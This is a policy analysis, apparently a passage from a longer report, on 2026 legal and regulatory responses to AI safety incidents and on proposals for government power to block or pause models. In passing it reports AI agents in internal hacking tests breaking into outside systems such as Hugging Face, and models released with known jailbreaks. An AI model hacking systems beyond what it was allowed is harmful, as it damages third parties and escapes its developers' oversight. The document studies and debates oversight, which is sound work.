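California sued OpenAI in mid-November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. Courts can order a defendant to end a nuisance, so the suit might restrict how OpenAI tests its models, whereas a penalty under SB 53 would not.

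The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission's power to restrict models wouldn't apply to the tests that caused the break-ins.

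| Action in 2026 | Before or after harm | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Before any known harm | None known |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | After release, but before any reported harm to the public | Fable 5 off the market for 18 days |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June and July | Before release and before any reported harm to the public | General release 13 days after the preview |
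| California's investigation and lawsuit, August to November | After | None so far |
| FTC investigation, from the summer | After | None known |
| European Commission's planned investigations, December | After | None so far |

The authorities that acted early used export controls or an informal request, while those that followed ordinary legal procedures acted after the harm. Their investigations came too late to stop the releases but can still deter other companies.

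### Proposals for a power to stop a model

OpenAI and Anthropic both want a larger role for government. On 3 June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models before release but have no authority to approve or block them, according to a post on longform.social. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill too, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

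While objecting to the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

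David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that regulation would serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic before the June order, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) raised a similar concern that OpenAI's request to California could create an obstacle for its competitors. The concern is reasonable because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But a revenue threshold like California's can exempt small companies, and a power to block the most advanced models would mainly affect the companies asking for it.

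OpenAI's main objection is delay. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that government control of access shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people defending computer systems, among others. This drawback is real, but its seriousness depends on the length of the delay, and 13 days is short. OpenAI also accepted the same drawback two months later, when it restricted access to Astra's advanced hacking functions. The objection is therefore stronger against long or unpredictable delays than against outside control in general.

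The danger of blocking models on weak grounds is harder to dismiss. Anthropic argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer. The argument is plausible, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex with six known universal jailbreaks. The government published no criteria and offered no appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called this "a backdoor licensing regime", and critics told Fortune that such a system lets officials favour some companies over others.

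These are good reasons to write down the grounds for a stop and let a court review them, but not to leave the decision to the developer. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson argued that it was "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. When OpenAI holds a model back, its competitors can take advantage of the delay or make a less careful choice. OpenAI's June proposal wouldn't solve this problem. Under it, CAISI could have tested GPT-6.1 Astra and found the same faults, but OpenAI would still have been free to release it.

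Jackson's argument is about releases, and a regulator with power only over releases would have had no authority over the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei's plan could cover those tests because it would put evaluators inside the companies. When OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June that the hacking test could continue, such an evaluator might have seen the same alert and would have had no launch date to protect. The evaluator would also have needed the authority to stop a test that day, which a power to block training doesn't clearly include.
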